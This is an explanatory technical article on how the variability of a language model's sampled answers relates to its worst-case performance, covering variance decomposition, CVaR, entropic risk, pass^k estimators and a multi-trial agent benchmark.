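# Consistency across a language model's sampled responses and its relation to tail robustness

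## Repeated answers to one prompt: consistency, variance and three kinds of tail

A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software that runs it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so the same prompt sent twice can produce two different answers. Often they differ only in phrasing, but sometimes one is right and the other wrong.

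Consistency is how little the quality of a model's answers varies under this randomness. Tail robustness is how good its worst results are, the "tail" being the bad end of the distribution of results. A consistent model may give few unexpectedly bad answers and still have poor tail robustness, because it can be wrong in the same way every time. Whether consistency and tail robustness are one property or two depends a good deal on whether one samples answers to a single prompt, prompts, or both.

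### Why the answers differ

Models write in tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. At every step the model assigns a raw number, the logit, to each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the model's operator can usually change. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support assistant with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. With logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and T = 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would look up the order every time, while sampling would deny the request about once in fifty tries.

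The chance of a denial depends heavily on temperature. With the same logits, it falls to about 0.1% at T = 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at T = 2. Two other common settings remove the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either can make a rare bad token impossible, but neither helps when the bad token ranks high.

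After each token is sampled, it joins the context and the model computes new probabilities for the next one, so an early difference can change everything after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just 20 tokens. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that drawing one token at a time amounts to an exact draw from the model's probability distribution over complete responses. This distribution is called the policy and is written π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. The policy includes the decoding settings, so for measurement purposes the same network run at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8 is two policies.

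Repeated answers often vary even at temperature zero, which software normally treats as a request for greedy decoding because the formula would divide by zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about a program for serving models, traces most of the remaining variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) distinguishes temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution, from rounding, which adds unpredictable noise to the token probabilities themselves. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, also faces variation from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal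 point out that a fixed random seed cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing. Any measurement of how much repeated answers differ includes the variation from whichever of these sources the experimenter has not eliminated.

### Agreement between answers

The simplest measure of agreement is exact match. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) applies it to multiple-choice benchmarks, where each answer is a single letter. Exact match is nearly useless for free text, since two good summaries of an article may not share a sentence. An alternative is to compare meanings. Semantic entropy, for example, groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.

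Another way to measure consistency is to set the text aside and give each response a score s(x, y), such as a pass or fail, a reward from a grading model, or a win rate against another model. Consistency then means that the score has low variance over repeated responses. This can disagree sharply with exact match. If the right answer to a question is A and a model replies B, C and D on three tries, no two answers match, but the score is 0 each time and its variance is zero. It sounds perverse to call that model consistent, but score variance is the version of consistency that can be compared directly with a tail, because a tail is also a property of the scores.

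One score-based measure of an agent's consistency is pass^k, the probability that k attempts all succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use another in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, record its success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The result is 1 if each task's runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail score, the measure equals 1 minus four times the average within-task variance. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as a separate dimension and measure it as accuracy under faults or rewordings divided by ordinary accuracy. Because this is a ratio of two averages, it can stay high while accuracy on a few tasks collapses, so it is not a tail measure in the sense below.

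### Variance within prompts and between them

Let m(x) be the model's mean score on prompt x. Within-prompt variance is the variance of the score around m(x) over responses to that prompt, usually averaged over prompts. Between-prompt variance is the variance of m(x) itself from one prompt to the next. By the law of total variance, the two add up to the variance of all scores taken together:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | x)] + Var(m(x))

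This follows from writing the distance of a score s from the overall mean μ as (s − m(x)) + (m(x) − μ) and squaring it. The two squared terms average to the two variances, and the cross term averages to zero because s − m(x) does for any fixed prompt. Wang (2025) uses the same split for benchmark results in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calling the within-prompt part prediction variance and the between-prompt part data variance.

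Two models can have the same mean score and total variance but differ in how consistently they answer each prompt. In an invented example, two models answer each of 100 prompts repeatedly, and each response scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Model A passes with probability 0.9 on every prompt. Model B always passes on 90 of the prompts and always fails on the other 10. Both have a mean of 0.9 and a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but all of A's variance is within prompts and all of B's is between them. On the outcome measure of Rabanser and colleagues, A scores 0.64 and B scores a perfect 1.

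With pass-or-fail scores, the mean determines the total variance. At a given accuracy, any decrease in within-prompt variance therefore means an equal increase in between-prompt variance. If a model becomes more consistent but no more accurate, its failures have become more concentrated on particular prompts.

Real models seem to fall between A and B. Wang found that the spread of success rates over benchmark questions is fitted well by a U-shaped curve, the beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p for a model of accuracy p. Under that curve, exactly half of the variance is within prompts and half is between them. More accurate models had a more pronounced U, which brings them closer to B. Temperature also shifts the balance. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise in the difference between them came from sampling at temperature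 0.8 and from variation between questions at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

Telling A from B takes more than one answer per prompt, because with a single answer each, both models pass roughly 90 prompts and fail 10. Sampling a few answers per prompt helps, but it biases the variance estimate. With five answers per prompt from model A, the observed success rates scatter around 0.9 by chance, and the naive calculation gives a between-prompt variance of about 0.018 when the true value is zero. Wang corrects for this by estimating the within-prompt noise and subtracting its share. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with five answers per question, omitting this correction gave relative errors of around 70% in the variances for model pairs, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't help, because every question has the same bias.

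More prompts and more answers per prompt also buy different things when one only wants the mean. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives, for an estimator of its own, a formula that holds equally for an average score. With N prompts and M responses to each, the variance of the average is

V_between / N + V_within / (N M)

Suppose the 100 prompts are drawn at random from a large pool with the same make-up. With one answer per prompt, the standard error is 0.03 for either model. With ten answers per prompt, it falls to about 0.009 for A but stays at 0.03 for B, because B's repeated answers add no new information.

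### Sampling noise and sensitivity to wording

Under these definitions, two phrasings of one question count as different prompts, just as two different questions do. Separating the effect of rewording a question from the effect of changing it requires a third layer of variance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits variance into parts due to the item, the wording of the prompt and repeated runs of the same prompt. The split assumes, among other things, that the rewordings are interchangeable versions of the same task and that the random effects are independent.

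Some studies lack the data to separate the effect of wording from that of random sampling. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, stray spaces, paraphrases and similar changes, and estimated how much of the variance in correctness came from these changes. The share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But they ran each altered question only once, so a changed answer could come from the new wording or from random sampling. They acknowledge this and treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The bound can be very loose. This design would attribute nearly all of Model A's variance to wording, even though wording has no effect on that model. The bound is probably tighter for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature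 zero.

*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, by sampling 128 responses from a small Qwen model for every pairing of system prompt and question. The differences between system prompts were larger than the sampling noise on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows strict output constraints, but smaller than the noise on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. As a result, automatic search for a better system prompt worked on IFBench but made no progress on the full AIME set, where the noise hid the differences it needed to find.

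The share of variance due to repeated sampling also depends on what is scored. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each. Repeated sampling accounted for 10.6% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, compared with 36.4% for the prompt version and 40.9% for the choice of model. For the number of ideas, sampling accounted for 33.7% and the prompt version for only 4.2%. The originality figure probably overstates the models' consistency a little, since each response's score was already an average over its ideas.

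Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put survey questions about values to 12 models, once with 10 random seeds and a fixed wording, and once with 30 wordings. In 49 of 117 model-question pairs, the two kinds of noise together exceeded the spread between models that the survey was supposed to detect. One of their cases seems to closely resemble model B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no variance over seeds, yet 25 of 29 rewordings of a question about homosexuality changed its answer. However, they queried that model at deterministic settings because its interface offers no seed, so the lack of variance is little evidence of how the model would behave when sampled.

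### Quantiles, CVaR and entropic risk

Variance treats good and bad surprises alike. A tail measure looks only at the bad side, or at least gives it more weight. The oldest kind is the quantile. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, defines the value-at-risk at level a as the largest value that the outcome reaches with probability at least 1 − a:

Q_a(s) = sup { v : Pr[s ≥ v] ≥ 1 − a }

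In Simeone's setting, the randomness comes from an unknown state of the world, such as whether a patient is ill. The formula also applies when the randomness comes from a model's sampling.

A quantile marks where the tail begins and carries no information about how bad things get inside it. Model A happens to show this at its most extreme. On any one prompt it passes with probability exactly 0.9, so its 10% quantile is 1, a perfect score. Lower the success rate to 0.899 and the quantile drops to 0. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids the cliff by averaging over the whole tail:

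CVaR_a(s) = (1/a) ∫₀ᵃ Q_u(s) du

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level a is the mean score of the worst fraction a of outcomes. For a pass-or-fail score with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)/a, or 0 if that is negative. A model with p = 0.95 has a CVaR of 0.5 at the 10% level because failures make up half of the worst tenth of outcomes. At p = 0.9, failures make up all of the worst tenth, so CVaR is 0.

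Entropic risk has no cut-off. It uses every outcome and weights the bad ones exponentially:

R_β(s) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−β s)]

For small positive β, R_β is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, so it is the measure that most directly links consistency to tail robustness. As β grows, R_β approaches the worst possible score. A negative β gives more weight to good outcomes, so training that maximises R_β is risk-averse when β is positive and risk-seeking when it is negative. For a pass-or-fail score with mean 0.9, R_β is about 0.84 at β = 1 and 0.45 at β = 5.

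### Three tails

None of these formulas specifies what counts as an "outcome". For a language model, we can define it in at least three ways, each of which gives a different tail.

The response-level tail is the worst fraction of responses to one prompt. One can compute its CVaR for each prompt and then average over prompts. The prompt-level tail is the worst fraction of prompts, ranked by their mean score m(x). The pooled tail is the worst fraction of all prompt-response pairs, regardless of prompt. The results for models A and B at the 10% level are as follows.

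| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Within-prompt variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Response-level CVaR, averaged over prompts | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt-level CVaR | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pooled CVaR | 0 | 0 |

Model A fails one time in ten on every prompt, so the worst tenth of its responses to any prompt are all failures, but its worst ten prompts average 0.9 like the rest. Model B always passes on 90 prompts and always fails on the other 10, which make up its entire prompt-level tail. B is therefore more consistent and has the better response-level tail, but it has the worse prompt-level tail. When responses are pooled across prompts, the two models have the same tail. Entropic risk at β = 1 shows the same pattern with smaller differences. Over responses it is 0.84 for A and 0.90 for B, over prompts it is 0.90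 for A and 0.84 for B, and pooled it is 0.84 for both.

Which tail matters depends on who bears the failures. If a user can retry, or a checker can pick the best of several attempts, A's failures are mostly a nuisance, but B will still fail on its ten prompts. If each request gets one attempt and all failures are equally harmful, the pooled tail is the relevant one, and the two models are equal on it.

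The pooled CVaR can never exceed either of the others at the same level. The worst tenth of responses to each prompt makes up a tenth of all prompt-response pairs, as do all the responses to the worst tenth of prompts, but the pooled tail is the tenth with the lowest scores overall. The values also depend on the level. At 20%, A's response-level CVaR and B's prompt-level CVaR both rise from 0 to 0.5, because passes now fill half of each tail.

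A and B are extremes. A model with 90% accuracy that followed Wang's beta curve exactly would have a response-level CVaR of about 0.71 at the 10% level and a prompt-level CVaR of about 0.33. It would be fairly dependable on most prompts but would fail about two times in three on the worst tenth.

Small samples are an even bigger problem when estimating the prompt-level tail, because ranking prompts by observed score picks out those whose sampled answers happened to be unusually bad. With five answers per prompt from model A, the lowest-scoring prompts would have an average observed score of about 0.62, although their true value is 0.9. With one answer per prompt, which Haase and colleagues describe as the norm in evaluation work, the estimate is 0 for both A and B, and it measures the pooled tail instead of the prompt-level one.

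## What a low variance proves about a tail

Measuring a tail takes many samples, so it would be convenient if a low variance guaranteed a good one. It does, but only for shallow tails. If a score has mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance), then

CVaR_a ≥ μ − σ √((1 − a)/a)

whatever the shape of its distribution. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, gives the formula for financial losses, where the tail is at the high end and the minus becomes a plus, and credits it to earlier papers.

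Suppose an invented model has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the guarantee with the CVaR that the model would have if its scores followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. (A score capped at 1 could not follow one exactly.)

| Tail level a | Multiplier √((1 − a)/a) | Guaranteed CVaR | CVaR if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
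| 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 4.36 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | none | 0.63 |

At the 1% level the formula gives a lower bound of −0.09, which is uninformative because the score cannot go below 0. Guaranteeing 0.73 at that level would require a variance 33 times smaller. The figures in the normal column are much more reassuring, but only because they depend on assuming a normal distribution, and the mean and variance alone don't determine how rare outcomes are distributed.

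### Where the bound comes from

The proof uses the law of total variance again, this time with the outcomes split into the worst fraction a and the rest. If the worst group averages d below the overall mean, the rest must average ad/(1 − a) above it to keep the mean where it is. The variance between the two groups is

a d² + (1 − a) (a d / (1 − a))² = d² a/(1 − a)

This cannot exceed the total variance σ², so d is at most σ√((1 − a)/a).

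The bound is exact when scores don't vary within either group. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the distribution: the score is μ − σ√((1 − a)/a) with probability a, and μ + σ√(a/(1 − a)) otherwise. In the example at the 25% level, the score is 0.73 a quarter of the time and 0.96 the rest. Models A and B also reach the bound. Their pooled standard deviation is 0.3, so the bound at the 10% level is 0.9 − 0.3 × 3 = 0, which equals their actual pooled CVaR.

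A distribution can attain this bound, so no tighter bound follows from the mean and variance alone. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) shows that a further restriction on the tail leaves the worst case unchanged until the restriction rules that worst case out. For instance, knowing that scores lie between 0 and 1 doesn't improve the guarantee of 0.73, because both scores in the worst case, 0.73 and 0.96, are within that range.

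The variance and the tail must also come from the same source of randomness. Within-prompt variance limits the response-level tail, between-prompt variance limits the prompt-level tail, and total variance limits the pooled tail. Low within-prompt variance alone proves nothing about how badly a model does on its worst prompts, as model B shows.

### Equal variances, unequal tails

A model that fails every time has zero variance. The bound is still correct, but it guarantees only that the tail is no worse than the mean, which is 0.

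Two models can have the same mean and variance but very different deep tails. Suppose that, on every prompt, one model scores 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability, and a second scores 0 with probability 1/82 and 0.911 otherwise. Both have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At the 1% level, the response-level CVaR is 0.8 for the first model and 0 for the second. At the 25% level the order reverses, with 0.80 for the first and 0.87 for the second. An evaluation based only on the worst quarter of responses would therefore rank the second model higher, even though it sometimes fails completely.

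Rarer failures barely affect the variance. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times, and harmful responses score 0 while all others score 1. The variance is about 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the model looks extremely consistent. Yet over a million requests, it would produce about 100 harmful responses. The harm is even easier to miss on a graded scale. If a model with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1 started to score 0 once in 10,000 responses, its variance would rise by less than 1%.

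Variance also fails a basic test for a measure of risk, which is that a model should never count as riskier for doing at least as well in every case. A model that always scores 0 has less variance than one that occasionally scores 1 and otherwise scores 0. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, penalises the standard deviation of the ratings that different people give the same response, rather than variation across responses or prompts. It does so partly because a controversial response needs more ratings before one can be confident of its mean. Zou, Chen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that this penalty is equivalent to a tail measure such as CVaR.

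### Why better models often have lower variance

A pass-or-fail score with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). The score is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and the mean of its square is also p. Subtracting the square of the mean, p², gives the variance. The variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95.

Above one half, any rise in the success rate lowers the variance. If training raised the success rate on every prompt from 0.5 to 0.95, the within-prompt variance would fall by 81%, and the outcome measure of Rabanser and colleagues would rise from 0 to 0.81. The higher success rate explains both changes, so they aren't evidence that training had a separate effect on consistency. Below one half, a rise in the success rate increases the variance. A model that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 on every prompt becomes much less consistent, with its variance rising from 0.09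 to 0.21.

A graded score between 0 and 1 with mean μ can have any variance up to μ(1 − μ), and this limit falls as the mean approaches 1. When a training method raises the mean and lowers the within-prompt variance together, dividing that variance by μ(1 − μ) removes much of the effect of the mean. For pass-or-fail scores, the ratio is the share of the total variance that lies within prompts, which is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. In the example where every prompt goes from 0.5 to 0.95, the ratio stays at 1.

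With pass-or-fail scores, the total variance also adds no information about the pooled tail, because the mean, p, determines both. Bounding the tail with the variance gives a weaker result than calculating it directly from p. At p = 0.95 and the 25% level, the pooled CVaR is 0.80, while the variance bound guarantees only 0.57.

### Entropic risk: variance first, then the tail

Expanding the exponential and the logarithm in the formula for entropic risk as power series separates the effects of the mean, the variance and the rest of the distribution:

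R_β(s) = μ − (β/2) σ² + (β²/6) κ₃ − …

Here κ₃ is the mean of (s − μ)³, which is negative when the distribution has a long lower tail. At small β the first two terms dominate, so training that maximises R_β should lower the variance as long as each unit removed lowers the mean by no more than β/2. Training penalises within-prompt variance if the expectation is over responses to one prompt, and between-prompt variance if it is over the mean scores of prompts.

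*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) derives how small β has to be for the approximation to hold, for agents that learn from rewards and with the opposite sign for β. For scores that span a range of width w, it proves that all the terms after the variance add up to at most β²w³/48, and that they are no more than half the variance term as long as β ≤ 12σ²/w³. For scores from 0 to 1, this condition limits β to 0.12 when the standard deviation is 0.1, and to 1.08 for model A's responses, which have a variance of 0.09. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the approximation does get poor fairly soon as β grows. For model A at β = 1, the mean and variance terms give 0.855 and the true value is 0.841. At β = 5, they give 0.675 and the true value is 0.449.

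The coin-flip and rare-failure models show the difference more clearly because their first two terms are identical. Their entropic risks over responses are 0.895 and 0.893 at β = 1, but 0.83 and 0.22 at β = 20. Mildly risk-averse training would therefore barely favor the coin-flip model, while strongly risk-averse training would favor it heavily.

Entropic risk has a second form, called its dual, which explains what happens at larger β:

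R_β(s) = min over Q of { E_Q[s] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }

P is the actual distribution of outcomes, and Q is any other distribution over the same outcomes. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q/P) under Q, which is 0 when Q equals P and grows as Q differs more from P. Zou and colleagues prove that the two forms are equal, and *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives the same result for a finite set of outcomes. One can picture an adversary who shifts probability towards bad outcomes but incurs a penalty for each departure from P, which is smaller when β is larger. The alternatives to P are slightly different policies if P describes responses to one prompt, and different mixtures of users and questions if P describes prompts.

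The adversary's best choice is the distribution Q* obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(−β s) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) gives this formula for costs. For any other Q, the quantity inside the braces exceeds R_β by KL(Q‖Q*)/β, which is never negative.

For model A, this reweighting raises the failure rate from 10% to 23% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 5. For the harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses, failures make up only 1.5% of the reweighted distribution at β = 5 and reach half of it at β = 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. As a rough rule, on a scale from 0 to 1, entropic training gives little weight to a total failure of probability p until β nears log(1/p).

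The dual also turns entropic risk into a guarantee about CVaR. Let Q be the distribution that contains only the worst fraction a of outcomes. Its mean score is CVaR_a and its divergence from P is log(1/a). Because R_β is the minimum over all Q, it follows that

CVaR_a ≥ R_β − (1/β) log(1/a)

At β = 20 and the 1% level, this bound guarantees the coin-flip model a CVaR of at least 0.60, whereas the variance bound guaranteed nothing. A high-β entropic risk can therefore give a useful bound on a deep tail if its value is known, but that value is about as hard to estimate as the tail itself.

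### Estimating tails from small samples

A CVaR estimate at level a from n outcomes averages only about n × a of them, so an estimate for the 1% tail of 1,000 responses averages ten. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses would be absent from about 90% of samples that size. The error bounds in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) also depend on the sample size and the tail fraction together.

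*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) reports prompt-level CVaR for language models at levels of 0.25 and 0.125, using 100 prompts. That leaves only about 25 prompts in the 0.25 tail and 12 or 13 in the 0.125 tail. In the smaller tail, a change in one prompt's score can move the result by up to 8 percentage points.

Small samples also bias tail estimates, in a direction that depends on the tail. For response-level tails the bias is optimistic, because a small sample usually misses the worst responses. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) prove this for entropic risk in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*. The logarithm curves downwards, so its average over random samples is lower than its value at the true average, and the estimated risk comes out too low. In their insurance example, where the size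 of losses is random, very risk-averse insurers substantially underestimated the risk even with 500 observations. Resampling the observed data doesn't fully correct the bias, because extremes absent from the data are absent from every resample. Their correction fits a distribution with special emphasis on the tail, then samples from it.

Within-prompt variance usually makes the measured prompt-level tail look worse than it is, because ranking prompts by observed score selects prompts whose sampled responses happened to score low, as well as prompts that are actually hard.

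Model A gives a clean illustration, since its prompts are all equally hard. Suppose an evaluator samples four responses to each of a large number of prompts. Direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives these expected estimates:

| Measure for model A | True value | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level CVaR, 25% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Response-level CVaR, 25% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Pooled CVaR, 25% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
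| Entropic risk over responses, β = 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Entropic risk over responses, β = 5 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

With four responses per prompt, about 66% of prompts have no failures, 29% have one and 5% have two or more. The estimate is 0.69 because the worst quarter consists of all the prompts with at least two failures, plus enough prompts with one failure to fill it, even though none of these prompts is harder than the others. The estimate improves slowly with more responses per prompt, to 0.80 with 16 and about 0.86 with 100. More prompts would not help, as with estimates of between-prompt variance.

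Suppose a second invented model scores exactly 0.9 on every response. Its true prompt-level CVaR is 0.90, the same as model A's, but estimates from four responses per prompt would be 0.90 for the consistent model and 0.69 for A. An evaluation of many such models would show a strong link between low within-prompt variance and a good prompt-level tail, entirely because of sampling noise.

Researchers in finance call this problem nested simulation. A bank draws market scenarios in an outer step, then runs further simulations in an inner step to value its portfolio in each scenario. The scenarios correspond to prompts and the inner simulations to responses. The CVaR estimator in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) ranks scenarios by their noisy sample means, just as an evaluator ranks prompts. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood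 Ratio Method* (2020) notes that such an estimate has high variance when there are too few scenarios and is biased when there are too few inner simulations.

*Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Gordy and Juneja, 2008) calculates the size of the bias. With m inner simulations per scenario, the measured tail looks worse than the true one by an amount proportional to 1/m. The bias is larger when many scenarios lie near the edge of the tail and when those scenarios are noisy. Gordy and Juneja reduce it with a jackknife, which combines the full estimate with estimates from parts of the inner sample so that the 1/m term cancels.

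Their result assumes that the true scenario values have a smooth distribution. Model A violates this as badly as possible, because all its prompts have the same true mean. Its bias shrinks only as 1/√m, and a jackknife would remove just part of it. Real models are probably closer to the smooth case because their prompts differ in difficulty, but the distribution is not smooth on benchmarks where many prompts have a success rate of exactly 0 or 1.

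Gordy and Juneja also work out how to divide a fixed budget. To minimise the total error, the number of scenarios should grow as the square of the number of inner simulations. An evaluator with eight times the budget should therefore use about four times as many prompts and twice as many responses to each. The best split also depends on the noise. When the within-prompt variance is high, sampling only a few responses per prompt can leave a large bias.

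A simple check is to rank the prompts on one half of the responses and compute the mean score of the lowest-ranked prompts on the other half. For model A, this split estimate averages 0.90, because bad luck in the first half does not carry over to the second. In general, the split estimate is too optimistic, since a noisy ranking misses some of the truly worst prompts. With many prompts, the true prompt-level CVaR lies between the expected values of the ordinary and split estimates, so a wide gap between the two suggests that the evaluator needs more responses per prompt.

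## Agents given the same task many times

When an agent changes a hotel booking or issues a refund, a failed run can leave wrong records behind. Evaluators therefore often run an agent several times on each task, and two measures of repeated success are common. If p is the agent's success rate on a task and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

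The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from code generation, where tests can often pick out a working program from many failures. The stricter pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, comes from τ-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites τ-bench's finding that agents that succeed on 60% of single attempts may reach only 25% over several trials. At k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1. Both capture randomness across repeated runs of a single task and are then averaged over tasks.

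For a task with c successes in n trials, τ-bench estimates pass^k as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The ratio is the fraction of those choices that contain only successes. Every group of k trials is a fair sample of k attempts, so the estimate is right on average. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With 18 successes in 20 trials, the estimate of pass^8 is 0.35.

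The shortcut of raising c/n to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, and gives 0.43 for the same task. The estimate is too high because overestimating the success rate by chance raises the result more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. The error grows as k approaches n. For model A, which passes every task with probability 0.9, the true pass^20 is 0.12, but the shortcut would give an average of 0.26 from 20 trials.

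### Why pass^k favors model B

Model A, which has a 0.9 chance of passing any task on each attempt, has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Model B, which always passes 90 tasks and always fails the other ten, has a pass^8 of 0.90. B's pass^k stays at 0.90 as k rises because its result on each task never changes, while A's falls with each extra attempt. A scores higher on pass@8 because it is almost certain to succeed at least once on any task, while B still scores 0.90.

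The power k makes pass^k very sensitive to improvement on tasks that the agent has nearly mastered and barely sensitive to improvement on the rest. At k = 8, raising the success rate on one task from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.57 to that task's contribution, while raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.004. An agent that began to succeed half the time on every task it had always failed would have a much better prompt-level tail and nearly the same pass^8. The weighting in pass@k is the opposite, which matters when developers train for pass@k.

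When responses are scored pass or fail, pass^k on one task is also the expected score of the worst of k responses, because the worst response passes only if all k pass. It is therefore more a measure of the response-level tail than of consistency. For example, an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent but has a pass^k of 0.

### Thinkingbox: 20 trials on each of 507 tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of simulated office work in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's support desk. A run passes only if the final database matches the expected one, with no missing or extra changes. On 30 of the 507 tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a requirement, such as not disclosing confidential information.

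Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Every trial starts from the same database and opening request, but another language model plays the user and words its later replies differently from run to run. The variation within a task therefore comes from the user's replies as well as the agent's own sampling.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks never passed | Within-task share of variance (estimate) |
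|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 | 43% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 | 58 | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 | 54 | 53% |

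The last column is calculated from the standard errors that Li and colleagues report. Squaring a model's standard error and multiplying by 507 gives the variance of its observed success rates over tasks. The rest of the total variance is within tasks, after a small correction for having only 20 trials. These shares are approximate because the standard errors are rounded.

Claude Opus 5 ranks first on both pass@1 and pass^20, which requires all 20 trials to succeed. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20, but its pass^20 is 17.6%.

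Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to real versions of models B and A, respectively. Their pass@1 differs by one point, so their total variance is almost the same. But Astra had mixed results on only 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3's even split of variance is about what Wang's beta curve predicts, while Astra and Opus 5 are far more consistent than the curve predicts.

The more consistent models have the worse prompt-level tail here. At the 20% level, which covers about 101 tasks, the measured prompt-level CVaR is 0 for both Opus 5 and Astra, because each failed more than 101 tasks on all 20 trials. Kimi-K3 failed only 31 tasks on all 20 trials, so its CVaR is above 0. Sampling noise can't explain the difference, because ranking tasks by noisy scores makes the tail look worse for inconsistent models like Kimi-K3.

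The pass^20 column seems to mix two estimates. Li and colleagues say they used (c/n)²⁰, where c is the number of successes in n runs, because the unbiased estimate gives 0 to any task with fewer than 20 successes and so barely separates models on hard tasks. Under their formula, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs scores 0.36. But the figure for Opus 5 is exactly 241 out of 507, the share of tasks it passed every time, so it seems to be the unbiased estimate. When only tasks with 20 passes count for every model, Opus 5 still leads Astra by 47.5% to 45.6%, well within the margin of error, and Kimi-K3 drops to 13.4%.

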